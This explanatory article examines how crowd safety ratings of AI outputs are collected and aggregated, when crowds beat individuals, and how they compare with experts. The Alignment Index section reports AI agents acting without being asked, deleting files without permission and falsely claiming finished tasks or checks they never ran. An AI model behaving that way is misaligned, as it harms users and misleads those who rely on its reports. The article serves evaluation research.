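# Crowd Safety Ratings of AI Outputs: When They Are Accurate, How They Fail and How to Protect Them

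## What crowd safety ratings are and where they are used

Crowd safety ratings are judgements by many people, most of them not specialists, about whether the output of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is safe. The rating scheme's operator combines these judgements into a label for one output or a score for an AI model. Developers use these labels and scores to train and test their models, and the public encounters them mostly as rankings.

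Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to get mould off bathroom tiles. The chatbot recommends applying white vinegar, then pouring on household bleach while the vinegar is still wet, a mixture that gives off chlorine gas. A company that collects safety data asks five paid raters, separately, whether the reply is safe. Three answer "unsafe", one "safe" and one "unsure". The company uses the most common answer, so it labels the reply "unsafe" in its published dataset. Unless it also releases the individual answers, people who use the dataset won't know that two of the five raters did not choose that label.

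The reply is the *item*, the thing that people rate. In other schemes, the item is a whole conversation or a generated image. The *rater pool* is everyone whose ratings may enter the result. The raters here are paid workers, but other schemes use volunteers or ordinary users of a product. An *aggregation rule* is the procedure that turns their answers into one label, score or ranking. The choice of rule can by itself decide the outcome. If the company had required four "unsafe" answers out of five, the reply would have passed with the same raters holding the same opinions.

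The company could check the crowd's ratings by asking a toxicologist. A trained specialist's safety judgement is called an *expert label* (or "gold label" in many papers), and researchers often use it as the standard of comparison. It is a good standard for bleach and vinegar, but it is much less clear who would be the expert on a joke about someone's religion.

### Three ways to ask

The raters in the bathroom case gave direct labels: safe, unsafe or unsure. Researchers have used this format for collections such as the DICES dataset of chatbot conversations. Its great advantage is that it asks raters directly about the safety of a single item, without comparing it to another. Without the "unsure" option, a rater who knows no chemistry has to guess, and anyone using the data can't tell that guess from an informed answer. But a one-word label doesn't show how bad the harm would be, who would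 suffer it or why the rater chose that label. The label also depends on the instructions. If the company never defined "unsafe", one rater may have been thinking of poisoning and another of rudeness.

In a pairwise vote, the rater sees two outputs and chooses the better one. The best-known collector of such votes is Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the site reveals the models' names after the vote. LMArena's *Learn how your votes power transparent AI progress* asks visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs".

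That question is about preference, so a vote on it is not a safety judgement. Suppose a second chatbot tells the user with the mouldy tiles to call a professional. Someone who wants the bathroom clean tonight may well vote for the answer recommending vinegar and bleach, and that would be an honest response to the question on the screen. The problem is worse with requests for dangerous help, because the person who made the request will usually prefer the model that complied to the one that refused. A scheme can ask "which of these is safer?" instead, but the vote still only ranks the answers, so one wins even if both are lethal or both are harmless. Chatbot Arena's ballot had a "both are bad" option, which helps a little, though "bad" covers dull and mistaken answers as well as dangerous ones.

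The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply let the user who asked for the reply rate it. These ratings cost little and come from real use, which paid raters can only imitate. However, many users never press either button, and each reply normally gets at most one rating, which cannot be checked against another. A thumbs-down may mean that the reply was harmful, or that it was slow, wrong, preachy or a refusal. The ratings also miss some harms entirely. A user who believes false medical advice has every reason to press thumbs-up, and a third party harmed by a reply cannot rate it.

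Operators can also infer approval from what users write. Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which ranks AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps), lists "Praise vs Complaint" as one of its signals. It appears alongside signals for task completion, steerability and the reliability of the agent's commands, and none of these four is about safety.

### From pairwise votes to scores

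A pile of pairwise votes is not yet a ranking. To get one, Arena's *FAQ* explains, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons and a relative of the Elo system that rates chess players. It gives every AI model one number, its rating R, and assumes that the gap between two ratings fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

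By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The online tutorial genai4a11 uses this scaling in its code for computing such scores.

If there are only two models and A wins 60 of their 100 contests, the odds in A's favour are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the rating gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), about 70 points. The ratings could be 1,535 and 1,465, or 1,035 and 965, because the formula uses only the difference. With hundreds of models, a computer searches for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models that never faced each other can still be compared through their common opponents.

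The formula also helps in reading a published table. On 22 November, Arena (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first for everyday chat, with a rating of 1,527, and Gemini 4 Argon second, with 1,520. A seven-point lead gives Carbon about a 51% chance of beating Argon, leaving aside ties and Arena's statistical correction for the style of an answer.

The more serious limit for safety is that the scale has no fixed zero. A high rating means that voters preferred a model to the others on the list, and no rating marks the point at which a model becomes safe enough to use. If every model started telling users to mix vinegar and bleach, the ratings might not change.

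### Where the ratings go

One use of crowd ratings is in safety test sets, which are fixed collections of prompts or staged situations that developers put to a model to see what it does. People can rate the model's replies or the test itself. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), a test set of 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behaviour, used human raters to check that the scenarios were realistic. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether any reply was safe. A reader who sees a test set described as "validated by human raters" therefore needs to check what the raters judged.

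Other AI models now often do the grading. *Pressure Reveals Character* describes this as standard practice for open-ended tasks and cites a 2023 result by Zheng and colleagues, in which OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. That result measures agreement on preferences rather than safety. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

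Ratings also serve as training data. A common method is to train a separate "reward model" to predict which of two outputs a person would choose, then adjust the main model so that its outputs score well on the reward model. LMArena told its voters that it shares some of their feedback with model developers. In October 2026 Arena described training on 5 million of its pairwise votes, together with written criteria, which lifted the image generator FLUX.2-dev to second place on the site's own text-to-image leaderboard. This is good evidence that training on votes can help a model win votes, but it doesn't show whether the model is safe. Such training does not steer the model away from dangers that voters fail to notice.

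In a public red-teaming exercise, participants try to provoke a model into unsafe behaviour, as visitors to the DEF CON hacker convention in Las Vegas did with several companies' chatbots in 2023. Somebody then has to judge whether each submission shows a failure, which is a rating task like the one with the five raters. Because participants choose what to submit and are trying to cause failures, the share of unsafe replies among their submissions is a poor estimate of how often an ordinary user would see one.

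Public leaderboards are the use most people have seen, and Arena is by far the most prominent. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard alone had 9,241,799 votes and covered 427 models, and its Coding Index drew on 1,064,228 agent sessions with 69 models. In one recent week, Arena counted 160,480 tasks that users had given to agents on the site. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, reports that the company claims tens of millions of visitors a month and that investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October, up from $1.7 billion in January.

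Arena makes its money from a paid evaluation service. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the service's annualised revenue at $100 million in June. Its customers include AI developers, so Arena sells to companies that it also ranks. This does not show that any ranking is wrong, but it is a reason to want Arena's methods made public.

Since July 2026, Arena has also shown automatic "AutoEval" scores for models that don't yet have enough human votes. In the same month, it launched a leaderboard that accounts for both factual accuracy and preference, which suggests that voters don't reliably prefer the accurate answer.

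### Arena's Alignment Index

On 8 October 2026 Arena moved closer to rating safety itself with its Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions with real users. According to IT之家, the index covers three behaviours: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely reporting that a task is finished, which Arena calls "deceptive completion". Arena names GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the highest scorers and finds that newer generations do better. It also reports that even frontier models have deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks they never made.

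These questions are about conduct, which a preference vote cannot measure. Live sessions also make sense because, as Arena argues, a fixed test stops working once a model recognises it as a test, and a session with a real user and a real task looks less like one.

Arena's summary of the index does not specify whether users, an AI judge or both apply the labels. A user whose files have vanished will probably find out, but a user who reads that all the checks passed may go away satisfied, never learning that the agent ran none. An AI judge with access to the session log could catch the false claim, but its labels would reflect any biases it has. Without knowing the source of the labels, readers can treat the index as evidence about agents, but not about how well a crowd judges safety.

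### Four reasons why ratings go astray

The one of the five raters who answered "safe" may have skimmed past the words "still wet". Such a slip is *rater noise*, a random error that any tired rater can make. These errors fall in both directions and on different items, so collecting more ratings per item lets them cancel out.

*Rater bias* is error in a consistent direction. If most raters in the pool know nothing about chlorine gas and tend to trust a fluent, well-organized reply, fifty of them will make much the same mistakes as five, but the result will look more certain. Correcting the bias therefore requires changing who rates or what they know, and checking the ratings against expert labels.

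In another case, a chatbot gives an adult frank advice on how to take a recreational drug with less risk. One rater, a nurse who has treated overdoses, calls the reply safe because it may keep someone alive, while another calls it unsafe because it makes the drug seem normal. Because they agree on every fact, this is called *value disagreement*. There is no mistake to correct, so the remedy is to decide openly whose judgement should count and to publish how the raters split along with the label.

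In *coordinated manipulation*, people or accounts act together to change the result, regardless of what they think of the item. For example, a company's staff might vote for its own model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* warns that voting sites without bot protection and other defences are open to attack. Because manipulated votes don't express opinions, the remedy is security work, which means finding out who is behind the accounts and limiting what any one party can do.

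A three-to-two split looks the same whichever of these produced it. Telling them apart takes information beyond the tally, such as whether a rater gives the same answer a week later, whether a specialist agrees with the majority, whether raters from different backgrounds voted differently, or whether the deciding votes all came from new accounts within the same ten minutes.

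## The conditions under which a crowd is more accurate than its members

Adding more ratings cancels out raters' random errors but not the biases they share. Mathematicians have worked out when this cancelling succeeds, and experimenters have tested what happens when raters can see each other's answers or talk. Most of this work uses trivia questions, guesses at the number of sweets in a jar, and forecasts. Researchers can check the answers to these questions, so they can tell whether a crowd is right or merely agrees.

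### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that one of the two answers is correct, that every voter has the same probability p of choosing it, and that voters err independently, so one voter's mistake does not change the chance that another will err. Under these assumptions, if p is above one half, a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one (both with an odd number of voters, to avoid ties), and the probability of a correct majority approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, that probability falls towards zero.

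Take three raters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or if exactly two are, which can happen in three ways (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432). The total is 0.648, about five points better than one rater alone. For any odd number n the sum is the same with more terms:

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

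Here C(n, k) is the number of ways of picking k raters out of n.

| Raters | Majority right if each rater is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each rater is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 45% |
| 3 | 65% | 43% |
| 11 | 75% | 37% |
| 101 | 98% | 16% |

The raters in the middle column are not experts and are only somewhat more accurate than a coin flip, but a large crowd of them is accurate if they make their errors independently. The raters in the right-hand column are individually only 15 percentage points less accurate, yet a crowd of 101 of them is wrong five times out of six.

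### Why a larger crowd makes a shared misunderstanding worse

Suppose that 30% of a rater pool know that mixing vinegar and bleach gives off chlorine gas. If the other 70% guess at random, about half of them will correctly say "unsafe". Individual accuracy is then 30 + 35 = 65%, and a majority of 101 raters is right more than 99% of the time. If the 70% instead find the chatbot's fluent reply reassuring and all say "safe", individual accuracy is 30%, and a majority of 101 raters will almost never be right. The raters know the same amount of chemistry in both cases, so the difference comes from whether the uninformed raters guess at random or all make the same mistake.

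Three raters from the reassured pool would still reach "unsafe" about 22% of the time, because a small sample sometimes includes at least two people who know the output is unsafe. Adding raters makes that less likely. It also makes the wrong answer look better supported, since a 70% majority among 101 people is much harder to dismiss than two votes out of three.

*Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, a laboratory study of anonymous group judgement, defines a question as "tricky" if people are likely to answer it confidently but wrongly. Tricky questions are different from difficult ones, which a crowd can cope with because people who have no idea tend to give scattered answers.

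A good average score can hide items that most raters get wrong. For example, raters might be right 70% of the time over 100 items because each has an 80% chance of being right on 80 of them and a 30% chance on the other 20. With 101 raters per item, the majority will get almost all of the 80 right and almost all of the 20 wrong. The majority labels will be about 80% accurate, and adding raters will not improve them. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold for each item, or at least for each kind of item.

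### Ratings on a scale

When raters give numbers instead of votes, a simple identity takes the theorem's place. Write xᵢ for the individual ratings, x̄ for their average and θ for the true value:

(x̄ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

The crowd's squared error equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their ratings. The proof writes each rater's error as the difference between the rating and the crowd's average plus the difference between that average and the truth, then squares and averages these errors. The cross-terms vanish because deviations from an average sum to zero. The economist Scott Page popularised the result as the "diversity prediction theorem".

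Suppose the true danger of a reply is 8 on a ten-point scale and three raters give it 4, 7 and 10. Their squared errors are 16, 1 and 4, which average 7. Their ratings also average 7, and the squared distances from that average are 9, 0 and 9, so the variance is 6. The crowd's squared error is the average squared error minus the variance, 7 − 6 = 1. If the three had given it 2, 3 and 4, the average squared error would be 25.7, the variance 0.7 and the crowd's squared error 25. Averaging hardly helps here because all three ratings are too low.

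Variance can't be negative, so by this measure the crowd is never worse than its average member. But it may not beat its best member (the rater who said 7 did just as well), and a few wild guesses can make the average member's error very large. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich for figures such as the number of assaults registered in Switzerland in 2006. The true figure was 9,272, and the average guess was 135,051. Across all the questions, the ordinary average was closer to the truth than an individual's first guess in only 21% of cases. The geometric mean, which gives huge numbers less weight, was closer in 77%. A ten-point scale limits this problem by capping how far off anyone can be.

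In the classic demonstration, published in 1907, the statistician Francis Galton analyzed nearly 800 entries in a competition to guess the weight of an ox at a livestock fair in Plymouth. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. Conditions were unusually favorable, because entrants wrote their guesses on separate cards, had paid to take part, and included many butchers and farmers. Researchers have since found that collective estimates beat most individual ones in several other settings, though Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, add that crowds do notoriously badly on many estimation tasks.

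James Surowiecki's book *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004) popularised the idea and named four conditions for it: diverse opinions, independence, decentralisation (people drawing on their own local knowledge) and some way of combining the answers. A pool of raters could meet all four and still tend towards the wrong answer about bleach. Later researchers have argued most about independence.

### How correlated errors shrink a crowd

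Raters can make the same mistakes without ever conferring. They may have read the same misleading article, or an ambiguous instruction may have misled them all in the same way. The cost is easy to calculate if every rater's errors have the same variance σ² and every pair of raters has the same error correlation ρ, measured across items. The error of an average of n ratings then has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent raters it would be σ²/n, so the n correlated raters are worth only this many independent ones:

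effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

| Actual raters | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 16.8 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

With a correlation of 0.1, which sounds negligible, 100 raters carry the information of about nine independent ones. However many more join, the figure never exceeds 1/ρ, here 10. The 900 raters between the last two rows add less than one independent opinion. An operator with money to spend would do better to look for people who make different mistakes. (The formula is exact for averages and only a rough guide for majority votes.)

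ρ is the correlation between raters' errors, and the operator can't estimate it from the ratings alone. Two careful raters will both score the bleach reply high and a cake recipe low, so their ratings will agree closely even if their errors are unrelated. To estimate ρ, the operator needs items with known answers, and must subtract those answers from the ratings before computing the correlation.

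In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) makes the same distinction between spread in the estimates and weakly correlated errors, and argues that weakly correlated errors make a crowd useful. Douven collected probability estimates from 15 AI models on 254 prediction-market questions. On 94 questions that closed after all the models' training data ended, a weighted combination of the estimates, with weights fitted on earlier questions, beat every single model and the usual averages. Douven also cautions that in large sets of human forecasts, the simple average is often only modestly better than a forecaster picked at random.

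### When raters see each other's answers

Rating schemes can themselves create correlation by showing each rater what the others said. Lorenz and colleagues tested this with 12 groups of 12 students, who sat in isolated cubicles and gave five successive estimates for each of six questions about geography and crime. For two questions they saw none of the others' answers, for two they saw the group's average after each round, and for two they saw everyone's estimates. The experimenters paid for accuracy and offered no reward for agreeing.

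When students could see each other's answers, their estimates converged sharply and they became more confident, but the error of the collective estimate did not change significantly. The true value tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range.

The paper's title overstates this finding. If the three raters who said 4, 7 and 10 all see the average and adopt it, the variance falls from 6 to 0, the average individual error falls from 7 to 1, and the crowd's error stays at 1. No rater becomes less accurate. Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data found this kind of improvement in individual estimates. The harm is that a reader sees three identical ratings and takes them for three separate confirmations.

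A larger experiment found that influence can also improve the collective answer. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) describes the experiment, which Becker, Brackbill and Centola had published in 2017. They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Of these, 1,040 worked in networks of 40, where they answered, saw the average answer of the people they were connected to, and revised their own answer twice. The other 320 revised twice without seeing anyone else's answers.

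In the 13 networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, individual error by 23%, and the error of the group's average by 10% (12% for the median). People who revised alone cut their individual error by only 3%, with no significant change in the group's answer. Becker attributes the group's improvement to people with better initial estimates, who revised less and so drew the average towards their own estimates each round. He also argues that the Zurich study was too small to detect such a gain.

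In the other 13 networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else, and the group's estimates moved towards that person's. If the central person's first estimate pulled the group's average towards the truth, the average's error fell by 43%; if it pulled the average away, the error rose by 19%. An operator who displays one prominent reviewer's verdict above the ballot creates this kind of network. Equal connections don't guarantee a more accurate average either. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the initial estimates were distributed.

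Most safety labels, however, are votes, so raters can't converge on a middle answer. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) ran 60 trials in which 20 people chose between two answers to a factual question, saw how the others had chosen, and chose again. Average accuracy rose by 9.3 percentage points in the 33 groups that began with a correct majority and fell by 6.3 points in the 26 that began with a wrong one. In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%.

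People who were wrong at first changed their answers more often than people who were right (21% against 13%). The same tendency improved the numerical estimates, but it did not improve the votes, because people in the majority see little reason to switch. Most of the switching therefore comes from the minority, whichever side is correct.

Letting raters compare scores before they vote doesn't reliably fix this. Suppose an operator labels a reply "unsafe" at a danger score of 50 or more, and the true score is 60. Five raters give scores of 20, 30, 40, 60 and 70, so their average is 44 and two of them would correctly vote "unsafe". After comparing scores, they revise them to 40, 45, 45, 45 and 60. The average rises to 47, which is closer to the truth, but now only one rater would vote "unsafe". Becker and colleagues found by theory and by reanalysing earlier experiments that this can happen.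 Their rule of thumb is to keep people independent when the group must vote, and to let them learn from each other when it can use another method.

For a scheme that collects labels, this means hiding the tally until a rater has answered, whereas many consumer review sites show it first. It also strengthens the case for an "unsure" button, because in *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, most of the learning came from participants who had admitted they were undecided.

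### When discussion helps

A rater who sees that eight people voted "safe" doesn't learn why. In a discussion, people can give reasons, and the results are often better. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*. An auditorium of 5,180 people wrote down answers to eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and had one minute per question to agree on answers to four of the questions. Finally, each person answered all eight again alone.

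The average of four group answers, from 20 people in total, had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 initial individual answers. Collective error on questions the groups did not discuss fell by less than 3%, so a second chance to think does not explain the difference. The researchers also could not reproduce the groups' accuracy with any of seven simple rules, such as taking the median or following the most confident member. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants rated "we shared arguments and reasoned together" highest as a description of what they had done.

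Discussion made the answers within each group more alike and increased the differences between groups. The average of five revised answers, each from a different group, was more accurate than the average of the whole auditorium's initial answers. A single large discussion would have lost that advantage because there would have been no other groups to offset its errors.

Discussion also helps most when people can recognise the right answer once somebody says it. *Online Deliberation Design* (2013) calls this kind of task a "eureka problem". The bleach case is close to one, because a single rater who mentions chlorine gas may convince the other four, who can look it up. When people can't easily confirm the answer, discussion tends to strengthen the group's existing view, whether it is right or wrong. The same review reports an experiment in which business students were more likely to put more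 money into a failing project when they decided in groups than alone.

Arguments can also come from outside the group. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, argue opposite sides of little-known questions about science and technology. They collected 507 decisions from human judges. Individual judges were correct 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% after it. In groups of judges, the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Individual judges did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

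Condorcet's theorem shows why crossing 50% matters. If judges were independent and every question were equally hard, a majority of 101 judges would be right about 4% of the time at the starting accuracy and about 94% of the time at the final accuracy. The starting accuracy is a poor guide to the public's accuracy, though, because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the topic. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be chance. No method of combining several AI judges significantly improved group accuracy.

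*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) reports a more favourable result from letting AI models talk to each other. Three small models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, first answered alone, then exchanged very short messages for up to ten rounds until they agreed. When the models estimated the number of plastic disks in each of 14 photographs of a jar, the squared error (on a logarithmic scale) fell from 0.195 for the average of a group's three separate answers to 0.164 for its agreed answer. Showing the models each other's numbers without discussion helped less. Discussion also brought their scores for 100 conference papers closer to the human reviewers' decisions and improved their forecasts of the 2026 football World Cup.

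Groups made of three copies of one model gained nothing from talking, as expected if the copies make nearly the same errors. Even the mixed groups did not always beat their best member. Google's model alone did better than the group on disks and football, and Anthropic's did better on papers, so nobody could have known in advance which model to trust. The gains were modest, and they came from many repeated runs of the same three models, which are a poor substitute for hundreds of different people. The results may also differ from those of the AI judges in Carro and colleagues because of the task. In every debate those judges read, one copy of a stronger model argued for a false answer.

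An operator who wants the benefit of discussion should first collect a private rating from everyone, then hold the discussion in several small groups that have no contact with each other, giving every member a chance to speak. If the operator keeps the private ratings, they can check later whether discussion changed the answer, and in which direction.

### Three questions to put to a rating scheme

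Before trusting a crowd's label, an operator has to ask whether the question has a correct answer, whether the raters do better than chance at finding it, and whether they make their errors independently. The bleach reply meets the first condition because a chemist could settle the question. To test for that condition, the operator can ask what evidence would make the losing side admit a mistake. If nobody can name any, the theory of accurate crowds does not apply.

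Operators should measure whether raters beat chance by testing them on items with known answers, separately for each kind of item. A hundred independent guesses between two labels will average 50% correct with a standard error of five points, so a score of 60% is good evidence of some knowledge, but 53% is not. The answers should cover many items of each kind, because raters' accuracy on a question about bleach can't be used to estimate their accuracy on drug doses. If raters score below chance, more ratings will make the labels worse until the operator changes who rates or what they know. The same test items can show whether raters make their errors independently. If the same raters keep missing the same items, the effective number of raters is far below the actual number.

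These results all assume that a correct answer exists, and a disagreement about values doesn't have one. When the nurse calls frank drug advice safe and the rater calls it unsafe, neither answer is correct, so Condorcet's p, the probability of choosing the correct answer, has no meaning. Both error terms in the diversity identity also can't be defined without θ, the correct value. Only the variance remains, and it now measures how much people differ.

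Ordinary sampling theory still applies to questions that have no factual answer. More raters give a more precise estimate of what the pool thinks, and raters recruited from one community still provide less information than the same number of independent raters. A majority vote may also be a fair way to decide such questions, since it gives each person an equal say, but a large majority is not evidence that the label is accurate. Many safety questions combine fact and value. For example, whether a piece of advice lowers the risk of an overdose is a factual question, but whether a chatbot should give that advice is a value judgment. An operator who asks about each separately can use the crowd's accuracy on the first and report how raters divide on the second.

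## Which safety questions crowds judge well, compared with experts

Whether a crowd can stand in for an expert depends largely on what raters need to answer the question. They can answer some questions just by looking, such as whether an image shows gore or a reply contains a slur. Others require them to interpret social meaning, such as whether a picture relies on a stereotype or a joke amounts to a threat. Judging misinformation requires checking facts, which anyone could do given time. The bleach reply requires specialist knowledge, as do most medical, chemical and legal questions. When an agent reports that it has backed up a user's files, raters need to know what the agent actually did, which they can't learn from the text alone. One reply can raise several of these questions, and a crowd may judge some of them reliably and others very poorly.

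### Visible content and social meaning

The most direct comparison of crowds with experts comes from a study of AI-generated images. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, Rastogi, Teh and their Google colleagues (2024) used 1,000 images and their prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that make image generators produce unsafe images. Five people trained in safety policy had already labelled each image safe, unsafe or unsure. The researchers then recruited 630 other raters, in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. About 32 of them scored each image from 0 to 4, once for harm to themselves and once for harm to others.

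The diverse raters flagged many images that the experts had passed, especially images involving bias. One prompt in that category was "beautiful secretary", and one rater commented that a secretary "does not have to be a woman". But the diverse raters also passed some violent images that the experts had called unsafe. Overall, the two groups disagreed more about bias than about violence or sex.

Both groups could see the blood, so they probably differed over how much is too much. An operator can settle that with a written rule and examples, which a crowd should then be able to apply. Bias is harder to write rules for. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the experts' policy may have gaps, and a rater trained on a policy that omits a stereotype has little reason to flag that stereotype.

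The paper also reports that 25% of images were safe according to most experts and unsafe according to the diverse raters. This is a poor guide to how often experts miss harm, because the researchers deliberately chose images on which experts had disagreed with each other or with the contestant who submitted the image. At most two of the five experts had voted "unsafe" on 76% of the images in the study, compared with 47% in the whole contest. The sample was therefore full of images that a contestant had flagged and the experts had passed. (The paper's text describes 36.6% of the sample as images that all five experts called unsafe, but its table gives that figure for images that none of them did.)

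In DICES, the earlier dataset of chatbot conversations, experts leaned more towards "unsafe" than the crowd did. Rastogi and colleagues do not explain the reversal, though they note that images are more ambiguous than text. Their choice of images may also partly explain it. The follow-up dataset, DIVE, may use the same raters, so it should not count as independent evidence.

### Checkable facts

Most of the evidence comes from fact-checking. The best-known study, *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021), used 207 news articles that Facebook's software had selected, mostly because they looked misleading or had spread widely. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. The crowd was 1,128 Americans recruited online, who each rated 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence, taking about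 36 seconds per article. Half of the raters also saw the publisher's name.

The researchers averaged the ratings of small crowds balanced between Democrats and Republicans and correlated the result with the fact-checkers' average, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Pairs of fact-checkers correlated with each other at 0.62 on average. When raters saw the publisher's name, a crowd of eight correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, not significantly lower than 0.62, and a crowd of 22 reached 0.66. Without the publisher's name, a crowd of 12 reached 0.57.

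This comparison makes the crowd look somewhat better than it was. The figure of 0.62 is the correlation between two individual fact-checkers, while the crowd was compared with the average of three, which contains less noise and is easier to match. If every pair of fact-checkers correlated at 0.62, a fourth would correlate with the average of the other three at 0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3), or about 0.72. The crowd therefore did almost as well as a single fact-checker, and a crowd of ten cost only about 90 cents per article.

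The crowd did better on the clearer articles, those on which all three fact-checkers agreed. With a single cut-off for calling an article true, a crowd of 26 matched the fact-checkers' majority verdict on 82.6% of these articles and 74.2% of the rest. So about one label in six was wrong even on the clearer articles. Allen and colleagues also stress that individual raters often misjudged headlines even when the crowd did well.

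Another experiment from the same year was much less encouraging. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) found that ordinary users could not effectively identify false news in real time, compared with professional fact-checkers. Machine-learning models that used the crowd's ratings also fell short, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time*, a summary from CSMaP, the researchers' centre at New York University. Timing may explain much of the conflict between the two experiments, because raters have little to remember or look up when a story has just appeared. Allen and colleagues warned that their own result might not hold for fast-moving news. The experiments also used different articles, which may also have contributed to the conflict.

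Later work is mixed too. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) gave American crowd workers a search engine and asked them to check statements by American and Australian politicians. The workers agreed little with each other on scales of 3, 6 or 100 points. Their ratings still separated true statements from false ones after the researchers merged neighbouring categories, which is a reason to ask a crowd for a coarse verdict rather than a fine score. Martel, Allen and colleagues (2023) argued for crowds in a review, *Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, but several of them had worked on the 2021 experiment. Augenstein, Bakker and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* that community efforts cannot replace professionals. The two positions are compatible, because Allen's team had proposed the crowd as one part of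 a system that still includes fact-checkers.

NewsGuard, a company that sells expert ratings of news sources and offers its data to AI developers, makes a blunt case against crowds. Writing for the company in *Why the ‘Wisdom of the Crowd’ Can’t Make Generative AI Safe*, Kane and McCoole (2023) accept that a crowd may be able to judge instructions for scrambling an egg, but argue that it can't judge whether Covid vaccines work, because people favour claims that fit their politics. They cite Godel's experiment and research in which fewer than 20% of the public could spot a false claim in the news.

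NewsGuard profits if readers accept this claim, though that does not make it wrong. Political belief biases raters, and in a one-sided crowd that bias will not average out. Allen's team balanced its crowd, which lets opposite biases offset each other but can't correct a false belief that both parties share. The 20% figure is for individuals, so it doesn't show how well a balanced group would do. In NewsGuard's own demonstration, ChatGPT-3.5 repeated 80 of 100 false stories when prompted, but this doesn't show that crowd feedback was the cause. Kane and McCoole cite a comparison of the company's analysts with the public on news sources, but none on AI replies.

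### Specialist knowledge

Lay raters often rate bad medical answers highly. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, 300 participants evaluated answers from doctors and from an AI model. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate ones. Participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers. An earlier version of the study, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), gives average trust scores of 4.26 for the accurate AI answers, 4.06 for the inaccurate ones and 3.85 for the doctors' answers.

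The way an answer is worded may be part of the reason. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, online participants also rated a chatbot's answers above physicians' for quality and trust, and the chatbot's answers contained more validation, praise and non-judgmental language.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated the same replies from three 2025 AI models to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and gave ChatGPT the best scores for accuracy and potential harm. The lay raters liked all three about equally. They also tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians judged those answers more accurate and complete.

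Fifteen raters is a very small sample, and the two groups answered different questions. The physicians rated accuracy and harm, while the lay people rated trustworthiness, clarity and whether they could act on the advice. The lay raters might have noticed some dangers if the researchers had asked about them, so the practical lesson is only that an operator should not use a trust score as a safety score. Lay raters are still the right people to ask whether a patient would understand a warning.

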